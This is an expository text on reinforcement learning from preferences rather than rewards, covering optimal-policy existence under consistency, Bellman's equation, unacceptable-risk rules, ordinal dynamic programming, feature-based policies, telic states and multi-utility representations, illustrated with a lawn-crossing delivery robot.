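A history is attainable if some policy has a chance of reaching it. A policy π is optimal if D(π | h) ≽ D(π′ | h) for every attainable history h and every other policy π′. An optimal policy must therefore be best from every attainable history, not only from the start. For example, even if a robot's policy never crosses the lawn, it must still specify a best action for after a crossing, because another policy could have led there. When a reward expresses the preferences, this definition agrees with the usual one in reinforcement learning, which requires the highest expected remaining reward from every attainable history.

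### Why a total preorder is not enough

An owner may have no optimal policy even if they can compare any two distributions and their preferences are transitive. Colaço Carr and colleagues show this with an example that has two actions and two observations, which translates easily to the lawn.

The robot starts on dry ground, and after each trip a fair coin decides whether the ground is dry or wet. If it is certain that the robot takes the pavement first and then finds the ground dry, the owner wants as many expected lawn crossings as possible. Otherwise, she wants as few as possible. Her preferences form a total preorder because each distribution gets a single score, which is the expected number of crossings in the first case and the negative of that number in the second.

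Before the first trip, no policy can guarantee dry ground, so the best plan is never to cross. Suppose the robot has taken the pavement and the ground is dry. Every trajectory still possible begins this way, so the owner now wants the robot to cross. If it crosses, its policy was not the best from the start, and if it doesn't, its policy is not the best from this point, so no policy is optimal.

These preferences violate consistency. Given a pavement trip followed by dry ground, the owner prefers L to P for the second trip. Mix both options half and half with a trajectory in which the ground was wet after the first trip and the robot kept to the pavement. The certainty is gone, a crossing now counts against the robot, and the preference has reversed. (Colaço Carr and colleagues demonstrate the reversal with a trajectory that starts from the other observation, which cannot happen in their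 environment. A trajectory that can happen, like the one used here, works equally well.)

The owner in this example is contrived, but the same problem arises with a more natural goal, that of the earlier agent whose score falls with the variance of its total. From the start, its best plan is to choose the opposite of the 0 or 1 it first receives, for a certain total of 1. But once it has received 1, the first reward is no longer uncertain, and choosing another 1 gives a certain total of 2. The original plan is no longer best, so there is no optimal policy in the sense above. A designer who can fix the policy in advance may not mind, since the original plan still has the best score from the start.

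Without consistency, there may be no best policy from the start. An owner might want the robot to cross the lawn with as high a probability as possible below 1, but rank crossing with probability 1 worst of all. A probability of 0.99 is then better than 0.9, and 0.999 is better still, so no policy is best because there is no highest probability below 1.

### The existence theorem

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that adding consistency is enough. Suppose that the preference relation, restricted to trajectories that can occur in the environment, is total, transitive and consistent. Then some deterministic policy is optimal. They also give a test for optimality. Write D(π | h, a) for the distribution that results if the agent takes action a after h and then goes back to following π. The policy π is optimal if

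D(π | h) ≽ D(π | h, a)

for every action a and every attainable history h before the end. In other words, it is enough to check that no single departure from the policy would be an improvement.

The proof uses the fact that if a distribution is a mixture of several branches, replacing each branch with one that is at least as good gives a mixture at least as good as the original. We can show this by replacing the branches one at a time. At each replacement, the remaining branches serve as the third outcome in the definition of consistency, so the mixture cannot get worse. By transitivity, the final mixture is at least as good as the original.

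Now take a policy π that passes the test and compare it with any rival π′, working backwards from the end.

1. After the final observation there is nothing left to choose, so the two policies tie.
2. Take an earlier history h, and suppose we have already shown that π is at least as good as π′ from every history one step longer.
3. From h, the rival takes some action, receives an observation and carries on. Replace everything it does after that observation with what π would do. Each branch is at least as good as before, so the whole is too.
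4. What remains is a mixture of the distributions D(π | h, a), one for each action the rival might take. There are finitely many actions and the owner can compare any two, so at least one action, a*, is as good as all the others. Replace every branch with the one for a*. Again the whole is at least as good.
5. Since π passes the test, D(π | h) is at least as good as D(π | h, a*), and so at least as good as what the rival produces from h.

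Repeating steps 2 to 5 leads back to the first observation. The same procedure constructs an optimal policy by choosing a best action at every possible last decision, then at every possible second-to-last decision, and so on.

The same-route owner has no Markov reward, but this procedure still works for her. After L she prefers LL to LP, so the robot should repeat L, and after P it should repeat P. The first choice is then between LL and PP, which she likes equally, so the robot can start with either. The damage-first owner has no reward of any kind, but the theorem also applies to her, and her robot keeps to the pavement. The theorem does not apply to the owner with no exchange rate, because her preferences are not total.

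At each history, the set of actions that are best when followed by optimal behaviour is the same for every optimal policy. A policy that always picks from these sets is optimal. The converse, that an optimal policy never picks anything else, does not follow from consistency, although Colaço Carr and colleagues state it and rely on it when they turn to agents that remember only some features of the history. For example, an owner might judge a distribution only by the best trajectory that has any chance of happening. Her preferences are total, transitive and consistent. If PP is her favourite, she finds an even chance of PP or LP as good as PP for certain. A robot may then toss a coin between P and L for its first action and still be optimal, although L is not a best action. Full independence rules this out because, under it, mixing in something worse always makes the result worse.

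### Bellman's equation as a special case

Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which follows from the theorem's test when the preferences can be represented by a reward.

Let r(h) be the reward the agent receives on reaching h, which may depend on the whole history, and let V(h) be the expected sum of rewards from h onwards under π. The test compares the expected total reward under D(π | h) with the expected total under D(π | h, a). Both totals include the rewards from before h, which are identical and cancel. This leaves

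V(h) ≥ r(h) + Σₒ e(o | h, a) V(h·a·o) for every action a.

V(h) is also the average of the right-hand sides, weighted by the probability that π gives to each action, so it cannot be greater than the largest of them. It must therefore equal the largest:

V(h) = maxₐ [ r(h) + Σₒ e(o | h, a) V(h·a·o) ].

This is Bellman's equation for rewards that may depend on the history. Every optimal policy π satisfies it, because taking action a once and then following π is itself a policy, so it cannot be better than π.

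With a reward, an agent can compare two numbers about the future, because what it has already earned cancels. Without a reward, the designer loses this cancellation, and an agent in a Direct Preference Process must in general compare two distributions over entire trajectories, including the past.

### Unacceptable risk

The owner who finds any chance of LL unacceptable, from the discussion of consistency, is a case of a general rule that Colaço Carr and colleagues adapt from Jensen (2012), in *Unacceptable Risks and the Continuity Axiom*. Let E be the unacceptable event, A(E) its probability under a distribution A, u a utility for each trajectory, and β a number below every value of u. The score of A is

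- the expected value of u, if A(E) = 0;
- β·exp(A(E)), if A(E) > 0.

In the formula, β must be negative, a condition missing from the published definition. The score then falls from β towards 2.718β as the probability of E rises from 0 to 1. If β were positive, the score would rise instead, so a larger chance of the unacceptable event would count as better than a smaller one.

Suppose each lawn crossing has a 10 per cent chance of breaking a sprinkler, and the robot can see afterwards whether it is broken. The owner wants fast deliveries but finds any chance of a broken sprinkler unacceptable. As before, a lawn crossing takes one minute and the pavement takes two. Let u be minus the number of minutes, and let β be −5. The table gives the score of each next action, assuming the robot acts as well as possible afterwards.

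| Situation | Pavement next | Lawn next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −4 | −5.53 |
| After P, sprinkler intact | −4 | −5.53 |
| After L, sprinkler intact | −3 | −5.53 |
| After L, sprinkler broken | −13.59 | −13.59 |

The robot keeps to the pavement as long as the sprinkler is intact, including in the third row, where it has already crossed once without breaking the sprinkler. Once the sprinkler is broken, every continuation includes the broken sprinkler with probability 1, so they all rank equally.

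These preferences are total, transitive and consistent, but no reward expresses them, even one that depends on the whole history. They violate independence for the same reason that the preferences of the owner who rejects any chance of LL do. They also violate continuity. With the sprinkler intact, a three-minute delivery is better than a four-minute one. Continuity would then require some gamble between a three-minute delivery and a broken sprinkler to be as good as the four-minute delivery. No such gamble exists, because the gamble is better if there is no chance of breakage and worse if there is any.

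A reward can still produce the same behaviour here. The robot could lose one point per minute and M points for a broken sprinkler. Crossing the lawn then saves one point but loses M/10 on average, so the robot stays off the lawn while the sprinkler is intact if M is more than 10. However, no value of M makes the robot refuse to cross at every nonzero chance of breakage. If M is 1,000, the robot crosses once the chance drops below one in a thousand. This matters to a designer who wants the robot to refuse however small the chance is, and who cannot say in advance how small it will be.

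### Whether a designer would want this rule

The last row of the table is a problem because, after an accident, the owner presumably still wants her parcel and would like the robot not to make things worse. If the garden has a second sprinkler, and E is the event that at least one breaks, the robot has no reason to spare the second after breaking the first. With the reward above, it would at least hurry, and it would also protect the second sprinkler if the penalty applied to each one. A designer could also rank options by the chance of E and use time to break ties. This ordering also has optimal policies without a reward, and it gives the robot a goal after the accident.

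The rule also gives odd results when some risk is unavoidable. Suppose that frost has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the sprinkler during any trip, whatever the robot does. No policy then has a zero chance of E, so the second line of the formula always applies and the owner's wish for speed never counts. She is indifferent between two pavement routes with the same risk, even if one takes an hour longer. A reward of −1 for a broken sprinkler and nothing else would then rank the available policies exactly as she does. The rule therefore differs from an ordinary reward only where the agent can avoid the event altogether, and few serious harms have a probability of exactly zero.

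Jensen discusses a further difficulty, raised by Larry Temkin, about a row of outcomes from A, the best, to Z, the worst, each a little worse than the one before. Someone might refuse any chance of Z in order to get A instead of B, but she would probably accept a small chance of C, since little is at stake. If B is as good as a gamble between A and C, and C is as good as a gamble between B and D, we can replace C in the first gamble with the second gamble. Once the B on both sides cancels, B is as good as some gamble between A and D. Repeating this gives a gamble between A and Z that is as good as B, which contradicts her refusal. To keep her refusal, she has to reject one of the small trades, transitivity, or the substitution of equally good things inside a gamble.

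The sprinkler's owner doesn't have to decide how much damage is unacceptable, because her sprinkler either breaks or doesn't. If damage ranged from a scratch to a burst pipe, she would have to draw a line somewhere. She would then accept a small chance of damage just below the line to save a few seconds, but no chance of damage just above it, though the two are nearly the same. Stefánsson (2021), in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, argues that this is a general problem for anyone whose aim, under certainty, is to maximize a continuous value such as lifetime income. Given transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, accepting the small trades conflicts with the intuition behind the refusal. Stefánsson also explores a weaker continuity condition that fits the intuition. For a designer, the rule seems most defensible when the harm is all-or-nothing and the agent can avoid it.

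### Ordinal dynamic programming

Backward induction without numbers dates back half a century. Dynamic programming solves a multi-stage problem by working out the best decision at one stage from solutions already found for the others. Mitten (1974), in *Preference Order Dynamic Programming*, replaced the numerical objective with preference relations and gave sufficient conditions for the method to still find an optimal sequence of decisions. He imagined a dialogue in which a computer presents the alternatives at each stage and the decision maker picks the best before the computer moves on to the next. He had in mind public projects with too many considerations for a simple measure of cost or benefit.

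In *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (1975), Sobel extended the idea to tasks that never end. In his models, whenever an optimal policy exists, there is also an optimal stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every stage. He also showed that standard procedures for improving a policy step by step still work without numerical rewards.

Mitten's decision maker needs preferences between partial plans at each state. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead use one preference relation over distributions of complete trajectories, which they consider more realistic because people usually give feedback on trajectories or parts of them. They also let the environment depend on the whole history. Henig (1994) had complained that Mitten, Sobel and others did not check whether their preference orders implied a numerical value function. If the orders did, the ordinal theory would only be a different notation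 for the numerical one. The Direct Preference Process answers this complaint, because a total, consistent preorder that violates independence or continuity has an optimal policy but, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, cannot be expressed by a reward.

Dynamic programming relies on monotonicity, which roughly means that improving one part of a plan never makes the whole worse. In older work, E. Kao proposed a preference-order procedure for a travelling salesman whose travel times are random. According to *Analysis of a Preference Order Traveling Salesman Problem*, the procedure is flawed because it relies on a myopic interpretation of monotonicity, though it remains useful as a rule of thumb. This kind of error can arise when a procedure chooses the best first leg of a trip without considering the second. For example, a driver has 15 minutes for two legs and can choose between two routes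 for the first, one that always takes 10 minutes and one that takes 5 or 14 minutes with equal probability. If the second leg takes 4 minutes, the 10-minute route is best, because the driver always arrives on time, compared with half the time on the other route. If the second leg takes 8 minutes, the uncertain route is best, because the driver is always late on the 10-minute route.

*Generalized Dynamic Programming for Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization* develops a version of dynamic programming that finds the optimum even when monotonicity fails. The dissertation *Multicriteria Finite Dynamic Programming* calls the conditions that guarantee monotonicity "fairly restrictive" in practice. The Direct Preference Process relies on consistency instead of monotonicity. The driver's goal is consistent because the chance of arriving on time is an expected utility over complete trips. Backward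 induction succeeds because it chooses the second leg separately for each possible first leg, then compares the first legs, each with its best continuation. However, it has to keep every history separate.

*Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) starts from an order on the rewards of single steps. Its example has two states. In the first, action a earns a small reward and stays there, while action b earns a large one but has a 50 per cent chance of leading to the second state, where the agent earns nothing for one step and then returns. A reward counts half as much for each step it is delayed. If the large reward is 2 and the small one is 1, always choosing b is worth 3.2 and always choosing a is worth 2. If the rewards are 10 and 9, b is worth 16 and a is worth 18. Both sets of numbers respect the order, but the better policy differs between them.

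Weng's solution is to have the designer name a reference point, such as an acceptable path for a robot crossing dangerous ground. The best policy is the one whose rewards most often beat those of the reference. This turns the order of rewards into numbers. Suppose there are three levels of safety, the lowest counts as zero, and the reference path has three steps at the highest level and one at the middle level. A step at the highest level then earns 4 and a step at the middle level earns 1, and any standard algorithm can use these numbers to find the best policy.

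The reference point is necessary because comparing histories directly, by how often a random step from one beats a random step from the other, can produce a cycle. Suppose there are five levels, with 1 the best. History X has 51 per cent of its steps at level 2 and 49 per cent at level 5. History Y is always at level 3. History Z has 49 per cent of its steps at level 1 and 51 per cent at level 4. Then X beats Y 51 per cent of the time and Y beats Z 51 per cent of the time, but Z beats X about 74 per cent of the time.

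Weng also assumes that only the number of steps at each level matters, not their order. This excludes the same-route owner, whose view of a second lawn crossing depends on the first trip. The Direct Preference Process can represent her preferences, but it requires her to supply them over whole trajectories, which demands far more of her than ranking three levels of safety.

### Finite tasks and known preferences

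The existence theorem covers only finite sets of observations and actions. With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. For example, if a robot can drive at any speed strictly below a limit, and faster is always better, no speed is best. Colaço Carr and colleagues leave infinite sets to future work, although robots commonly have a continuous range of positions and movements. The proof also needs a finite horizon because backward induction starts from the last step, so it does not carry over to tasks that never end.

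Even finite tasks can be too large for the procedure. With two actions and two observations, the number of histories quadruples with every step and exceeds a trillion after 20 steps. A practical agent has to base its choices on a few features of its history.

The theory also takes the preference relation as given. Colaço Carr and colleagues deliberately set aside how people give feedback, so they do not say how an agent would learn the relation, how many comparisons it would need, or what happens when people answer inconsistently. In the sprinkler example, an owner who compares recordings of finished deliveries can show that she prefers an intact sprinkler to a broken one, but we cannot tell from her ranking whether she would accept a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking it.

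## Preferences over features and actions

In a very long conversation, a language model may have access to only the most recent messages when it chooses a reply. Colaço Carr and colleagues call such a summary of the history a feature, and they call the rule that assigns a feature to each history a feature map. In their main example, the feature consists of the last few observations and the actions between them.

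People who give feedback also rarely judge whole trajectories. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to summarize texts by asking people which of two summaries of the same text was better, which amounts to comparing two actions after one observation. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare short segments of behaviour. Such comparisons are easier than comparing entire conversations or games, but the theorem that guarantees an optimal policy requires preferences over complete trajectories. The designer therefore has to decide how to derive preferences over trajectories from these narrower comparisons.

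### When a feature is enough to act on

A feature-based policy gives the same action probabilities after any two histories with the same length and feature. An action is optimal after a history if it is best when followed by optimal behaviour. For preferences that are total, transitive and consistent, Colaço Carr and colleagues state that an optimal feature-based policy exists if and only if, for each length and feature, some action is optimal after every attainable history with that length and feature.

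Suppose the lawn robot's feature is its latest observation, which is always o. For the same-route owner, only L is optimal after L, and only P is optimal after P. The feature is the same after both histories, but no action is optimal after both. A robot that always crosses the lawn still produces LL, but it isn't optimal because it would also cross the lawn after first taking the pavement. If the feature is instead the last route taken, the robot can repeat that route, and this policy is best from every history.

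Consistency alone doesn't guarantee the "only if" half of the condition. For example, the preferences of the owner who judges only by the best possible trajectory are consistent, but they allow an optimal policy to pick actions that aren't optimal. The condition holds for deterministic policies, and for all policies if the preferences satisfy independence.

### Preferences over frequencies

This condition is hard to check because the designer must first know the optimal actions after every history. Colaço Carr and colleagues therefore offer a second condition that starts from preferences over feature-action pairs.

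Let xₜ be the feature just before the agent takes its action aₜ at step t, and give each step a weight wₜ that is at least zero, with at least one weight above zero. Under a distribution D over trajectories, the weighted frequency of a pair (x, a) is

f(x, a | D) = Σₜ wₜ · P(xₜ = x and aₜ = a) / Σₜ wₜ.

With equal weights, this is the expected share of steps at which the agent has feature x and takes action a. With weights that shrink by a constant factor, early steps count for more. The frequencies of all pairs add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and an owner can have preferences over such distributions. A preference ≽* over frequencies then induces a preference over trajectories:

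A ≽ B exactly when f(· | A) ≽* f(· | B).

The table gives the frequencies for the lawn with equal weights. In the last column, "start" is the feature before the first trip.

| Behaviour | Feature: latest observation | Feature: last route taken |
|---|---|---|
| LL for certain | (o, L) 1 | (start, L) and (L, L) ½ each |
| PP for certain | (o, P) 1 | (start, P) and (P, P) ½ each |
| Coin toss before each trip | (o, L) and (o, P) ½ each | (start, L) and (start, P) ¼ each; (L, L), (L, P), (P, L) and (P, P) ⅛ each |
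| One coin toss, then the same route again | (o, L) and (o, P) ½ each | (start, L), (start, P), (L, L) and (P, P) ¼ each |

If the feature is the latest observation, the two coin-tossing robots have identical frequencies. Any preference over frequencies would rank them equally, but the same-route owner prefers the robot that tosses once, so no such preference induces hers. The frequencies would be identical under other weights too, because each robot takes each route with probability ½ on both trips. If the feature is the last route, the chance of repeating the route is twice the combined frequency of (L, L) and (P, P), so her preference over trajectories is the same as a preference for a higher combined frequency of these two pairs.

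### The Markov Feature Assumption

Even if an owner cares only about frequencies, the environment may depend on something that the feature leaves out. The Markov Feature Assumption excludes this. For any two attainable histories of the same length with the same feature, it requires that

- each action leads to each next observation with the same probability after both;
- the same action and observation lead to the same next feature after both.

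Suppose the robot makes three trips and remembers its last route. If a gardener closes the lawn after two crossings, the first requirement fails, because LL and PL have the same feature but different next observations. The second requirement fails if the robot instead remembers only the route before last. LL and LP then both have the feature L, but after one more trip the feature will be L for the history that began with LL and P for the one that began with LP.

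Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some feature-based policy is optimal if the Markov Feature Assumption holds and a total, transitive and consistent preference over frequencies induces the owner's preference over trajectories. The frequencies over a whole trajectory are a mixture of those so far and those still to come, in proportions set by the weights. After a given history, the part so far is fixed, and by consistency, mixing it in never reverses a preference between futures, so the agent can compare futures alone. This gives much of the convenience of using rewards, where past rewards cancel when the agent compares futures.

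The policy comes from working backwards. At the last step, the future is a single feature-action pair, so the best action depends only on the feature. At earlier steps, histories with the same feature lead to the same future features with the same probabilities, so the best action again depends only on the feature.

In the lawn example, the next observation is always o, so the assumption holds with either feature map. The same-route owner has an optimal feature-based policy with one map but not the other purely because of what she wants.

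### From frequencies to a reward

If the preference over frequencies also satisfies independence and continuity, a reward on feature–action pairs expresses the owner's preference over trajectories, with wₜ as the weight of step t. Colaço Carr and colleagues also prove the converse, that any preference such a reward expresses comes from a preference over frequencies that satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The same-route owner can give a reward of 1 for (L, L) and (P, P) and 0 for the other pairs. This reward is Markov once the observation includes the last route, whereas the earlier proof that she has no Markov reward relied on the robot observing only o.

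The reward is not unique, even up to scaling and adding a constant. If the owner also gives a reward of 5 for the first trip whichever route the robot takes, every total rises by 5 and the ranking of trajectories stays the same. The first trip is now worth more than a repeat, but the robot never has to choose between them.

The damage-first owner has no reward, but the theorem about feature-based policies still applies to her. With the last route as the feature, damage is a sum over pairs: 1 for (start, L), 1 for (P, L), 3 for (L, L) and 0 for the rest. Minutes add up in the same way, so ranking frequencies by damage and then by time gives her preference. Her robot doesn't need memory, because the pavement is the best choice after either first trip. But the theorem can't be used to show this with the latest observation as the feature. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip has the same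 frequencies as one that tosses only once, but the first does 1.5 units of expected damage and the second does 2. So the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

To use data on short segments, Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest taking the last few steps as the feature. People's preferences over segments then serve as the preference over feature–action pairs, and the formula extends them to trajectories. This adds an assumption that the segment data cannot confirm. Suppose a robot makes three trips and its owner wants it to take the same route each time. Consider two robots that pick their first route at random. The first then either never switches or switches after every trip, with equal chances. The second always switches exactly once, after the first or second trip with equal chances. If the feature is the last route, both robots produce each feature–action pair equally often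 at every step, yet the first succeeds half the time and the second never does. When comparing segments of two trips, this owner gives the same answers as someone who wants as few switches as possible, so the designer cannot tell from her answers which goal she has.

### Features derived from the goal

In all of these approaches, the designer picks the feature map. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, instead start from the goal and derive the distinctions that an agent should make. For example, a hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, while a cold person sorts the same objects by whether they give heat. Like Bowling and colleagues, they take a goal to be a preference relation over distributions of histories. They group equally preferred distributions together and call each group a telic state, from the Greek *telos*, meaning end or purpose.

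The same-route owner divides the four lawn trajectories into two telic states, one containing LL and PP and the other LP and PL. The fewest-crossings owner has three, because she distinguishes LL from PP. When chance affects the route, the same-route owner has a separate telic state for each probability of repeating it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of someone walking to a park. If she only wants to get there, all routes belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee, the routes that pass her favourite café form a separate telic state.

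The 2023 paper applies the idea to rats. Each rat sniffed an odour and then poked its nose into one of two wells for sugar water. Two odours each indicated one well, and a third meant the rat could choose either. One well gave either more sugar water or a shorter wait, and the experimenters changed which well was better between blocks of trials. Amir and colleagues described a rat's goal with three weights: on large rather than small amounts, short rather than long waits, and right rather than left pokes. For each rat, they fixed the sum of the squared weights at 1 and chose the weights that gave its behaviour the highest score. The real rats had significantly larger weights on amount and waiting time than simulated rats that chose at random, but not on side.

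This fits what one would expect rats to want, but it is weak evidence that rats group experiences into telic states. The score is a weighted sum of three average differences, so the best weights are those differences scaled to the required size. If the apparatus gave a rat mostly long waits whatever the rat did, the fitted weights would suggest that it wanted long waits. The comparison with random choice helps detect such cases, but the fitted weights don't correct for them.

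### Reaching a telic state

An agent can also learn directly from telic states. Amir and colleagues measure a policy's distance from a telic state by comparing the policy's distribution over histories with the nearest distribution in that state. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. The agent then adjusts its policy in small steps to reduce this distance. If the lawn robot tosses a coin before each trip, its distance from the telic state of certain repetition is one bit, and the probability that it repeats its route in all of N deliveries is 2⁻ᴺ. More generally, by Sanov's theorem, the chance that N sampled histories look as if they belong to the telic state shrinks exponentially with N, at a rate equal to the distance.

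The method can stall if the policy is too simple. Suppose the robot cannot remember its first route and can adjust only its overall chance of crossing the lawn, which starts at ½. The nearest distribution in which the robot always repeats its route gives LL and PP probability ½ each, so half the trips in it cross the lawn. The update rule sets the robot's chance of crossing to that proportion, so it stays at ½, where the robot is least likely to repeat its route.

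In *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024) consider an agent that can change its policy only a little at a time. They call a set of telic states controllable if the agent can reach each one from its default policy in finitely many updates, none of which exceeds a fixed limit on the divergence between the old policy and the new. When a state is out of reach, their algorithm creates a stepping stone:

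1. Find the distribution in the unreachable state that is nearest to what the default policy produces.
2. Mix the two, moving as far towards the unreachable state as the limit allows.
3. Form a new telic state around this mixture and rank it between the default and the unreachable state.

The 2025 paper compares this to the opening of a chess game, when checkmate is too far off to guide a move and an aim like controlling the centre is more useful.

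In the 2024 paper's example, a walker takes 30 random steps along a line and wants to end near 2 and not near −2. It can tell policies apart only if their chances of success differ by more than a threshold. Amir and colleagues report that moving the target from 2 to 2.5 puts it out of reach at a limit of one bit per step, but that a stepping stone brings it back. The published numbers do not support this. The stepping-stone policy moves the walker 1.37 units per step on average, which would take it to about 41 after 30 steps. By the paper's own formulas, a policy with an average step of 1/12 and a standard deviation of ½ already favours the new target by twice the required margin, and it uses only about half a bit per step. The example therefore illustrates the algorithm without showing that this walker needed it.

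The threshold also means that this kind of equivalence is not transitive, as with the cups of coffee, so it does not divide policies into separate groups. The worked example avoids this problem by using fixed cut-off points.

The algorithm also changes the goal by ranking the stepping stone above the default policy. Amir and colleagues welcome this because they want to explain how an agent acquires its goals. A designer whose robot did the same would have to check that she shares the added preference.

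### How much history an agent must keep

Amir and colleagues propose that an agent estimate which telic state its history belongs to and choose its next action based only on that estimate. They predict that such agents would learn faster than conventional ones when a reward comes only after the agent makes a long sequence of visits in the right order, but they do not test this prediction.

The proposal fails for the same-route owner. After one trip she has no reason to prefer L to P, so both histories belong to the same telic state, and a robot that records only the telic state cannot repeat its route. Two histories can be equally good so far and still require different actions. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping loses information and may not lead to optimal choices.

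A stricter rule for merging histories comes from Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*. His subject is a person who decides how much to consume in each period while outside circumstances change at random, and whose tastes may depend on the past, for instance through habit. The person's preferences compare pairs of a history and a plan for what follows, so they can rank the same plan after two different pasts. Haskell merges two histories of the same length if

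1. the outside circumstances are currently the same;
2. every plan is exactly as good after one history as after the other;
3. the two histories still qualify for merging after the same consumption and the same next circumstances.

The second condition distinguishes L from P for the same-route owner, because crossing the lawn next is better after L than after P. The third condition, like the second half of the Markov Feature Assumption, lets the agent update its summary without going back to the full history.

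Haskell proves that the merged histories are enough to compute the value of any plan recursively, from current consumption and the value of what comes next. The proof assumes six axioms and a technical condition on the available plans. One of the axioms, dynamic consistency, requires that a plan be at least as good as another now if it turns out at least as good in every possible next circumstance. He also proves that any other summary that the person can update step by step, and that supports the same recursive values, must keep at least the distinctions that the merged histories keep. If the choices open to the person also depend only on the merged histories, then under standard technical conditions dynamic programming on the merged histories yields an optimal policy for the original problem.

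How much this saves depends on the preferences, and some may require the entire history. The summary can also hold more than the agent needs to choose well. Haskell's theorem concerns amounts of consumption, so it doesn't cover the lawn example, but his merging rule still applies. Suppose there are three trips and the owner counts all the repeats on a whole trajectory. After either LL or PL, the best next action is L. But LLL has two repeats and PLL has one, so the rule doesn't merge LL and PL. The agent can choose its next action from the last route alone, but to compute the value of a whole trajectory it also needs a count of past repeats. If the owner's preferences at each stage concern only repeats still to come, the last route is enough for both.

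### Asking people which features matter

A designer who doesn't know which features matter to someone can ask. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, a paper submitted anonymously to the Reinforcement Learning Conference, tests this on single choices rather than sequences of actions. If a person says only that one mushroom is better than another, the designer can't tell whether colour, smell or size made the difference, so the method adds two kinds of question.

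One kind of question is about each feature separately, such as which mushroom has the better colour. The learning algorithm fits a reward that is a weighted sum of feature scores, and it has to predict both the overall choices and the answers about features.

In the other kind, the person describes which features mattered. The algorithm treats any feature the person leaves out as irrelevant to that choice and creates new comparisons by swapping its values between the two items. If two mushrooms differ in three features that the person did not mention, there are seven ways to swap one or more of them, so one answer yields seven further comparisons. A less cautious version would let unmentioned features take any value, but the researchers only swapped values because a feature that is irrelevant to one choice may matter in another.

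The first test used simulated people who answered perfectly. The mushrooms had six features with three possible values each, and one, three or all six features affected the reward. The full method learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than comparisons alone, and its advantage was greatest when few features mattered. Each kind of question also helped on its own. A second test used 20 reward functions for choosing flights, with descriptions that real people had written for an earlier study. The language model GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features, and the method again did better than comparisons alone.

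Finally, 36 people answered 30 questions each about mushrooms. Twelve made only overall comparisons, twelve also compared features, and twelve did both and described what mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate rewards. The second group took significantly longer than the first and found the task harder, but the third did not take significantly longer than the first. This is odd because the third group had the most to do, and with twelve people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. The researchers also gave participants reward functions to use instead of their own tastes and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the participants knew exactly which features counted. People may find it harder to say which features their own preferences depend on.

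The method also needs a suitable list of features. If the list contains only the first and second routes, the same-route owner cannot say whether she prefers lawn or pavement on the second trip, because her preference depends on the first route. She can easily state a preference if the list includes whether the routes match. The researchers mention a similar case in which someone prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size in themselves.

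The damage-first owner could mislead the algorithm even if she answers truthfully. She prefers PP to LL and says that only damage mattered. Swapping the times gives a comparison between no damage in two minutes and four units of damage in four minutes. No real pair of trajectories looks like this, but the algorithm correctly predicts that she would choose the undamaged lawn. Together, the two comparisons push the learned weight on time towards zero. The algorithm won't learn that she prefers the faster of two routes that do equal damage unless its data also include her choices between such routes.

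## Incomparable histories and strict priorities

No single utility can represent the preferences of the owner with no exchange rate or those of the damage-first owner, but two utilities, one for damage and one for time, are enough for either. The owner with no exchange rate considers one option at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on both utilities. The damage-first owner considers time only when damage is tied.

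### How many utilities a partial preorder needs

Drago, Mussi and Metelli, in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, study decision processes in which a partial preorder over trajectories takes the place of the reward. A list of utilities u₁, …, uₘ is compatible with the preorder if

A ≽ B exactly when uᵢ(A) ≥ uᵢ(B) for every i.

Two trajectories are then incomparable when one utility favours the first and another favours the second. For the owner with no exchange rate, minus damage and minus minutes are compatible utilities. Their values are (0, −4) for PP, (−1, −3) for LP and PL, and (−4, −2) for LL. A single utility cannot represent these preferences, because it would make every pair of trajectories comparable.

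The smallest number of compatible utilities is the order dimension of the preorder. If we treat equally good trajectories as one item, the order dimension is the smallest number of total orders without ties such that A is better than B exactly when every order puts A above B. Numbering the trajectories by their position in each order gives one compatible utility per order. Conversely, each utility in a compatible list gives a total order if we use the other utilities to break its ties, so no compatible list can be shorter than the order dimension.

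Computing this number is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Even deciding whether three utilities are enough is NP-hard. Drago and colleagues therefore propose a faster method that may use more utilities than necessary. They illustrate it with seven trajectories, ranked here from worse to better:

1 < 2 < 6
1 < 4 < 5 < 6
3 < 7 < 5

Any pair that these chains do not connect is incomparable. The method has three steps:

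1. Cover the trajectories with as few chains as possible. Here the chains are 1–2–6, 3–7–5 and 4 alone. Three are necessary because 2, 4 and 7 are incomparable with one another.
2. For each chain, arrange all seven trajectories in an order that respects the preferences and puts each member of the chain above everything incomparable with it.
3. Use each trajectory's position in each order as a utility.

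| Chain placed high | Order from worst to best |
|---|---|
| 1–2–6 | 3, 7, 1, 4, 5, 2, 6 |
| 3–7–5 | 1, 2, 4, 3, 7, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 4, 5, 6 |

Trajectory 2 has utilities (6, 2, 2) and trajectory 4 has (4, 3, 5), so they are incomparable. Trajectory 5 has (5, 6, 6), which is higher than trajectory 4 on all three utilities. The method works because two incomparable trajectories always lie in different chains, and each ranks above the other in its own chain's order.

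In this example the third order is unnecessary because the first two already disagree about every incomparable pair, so two utilities are enough. The method also produces three utilities in the lawn example, where the owner needs only two. The method's running time is polynomial in the number of trajectories, but that number grows exponentially with the length of the task.

### Comparing policies by dominance

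As the coin toss between PP and LL showed, a ranking of trajectories doesn't fully determine how to rank policies that produce them with different probabilities. In one of Drago and colleagues' examples, one policy produces the best of three trajectories and the middle one with probability 0.5 each, and another produces the best with probability 0.8 and the worst with probability 0.2. The second policy is better if the utilities are 4, 2 and 0, but the first is better if they are 4, 2 and −2, and both sets of utilities are compatible with the ranking.

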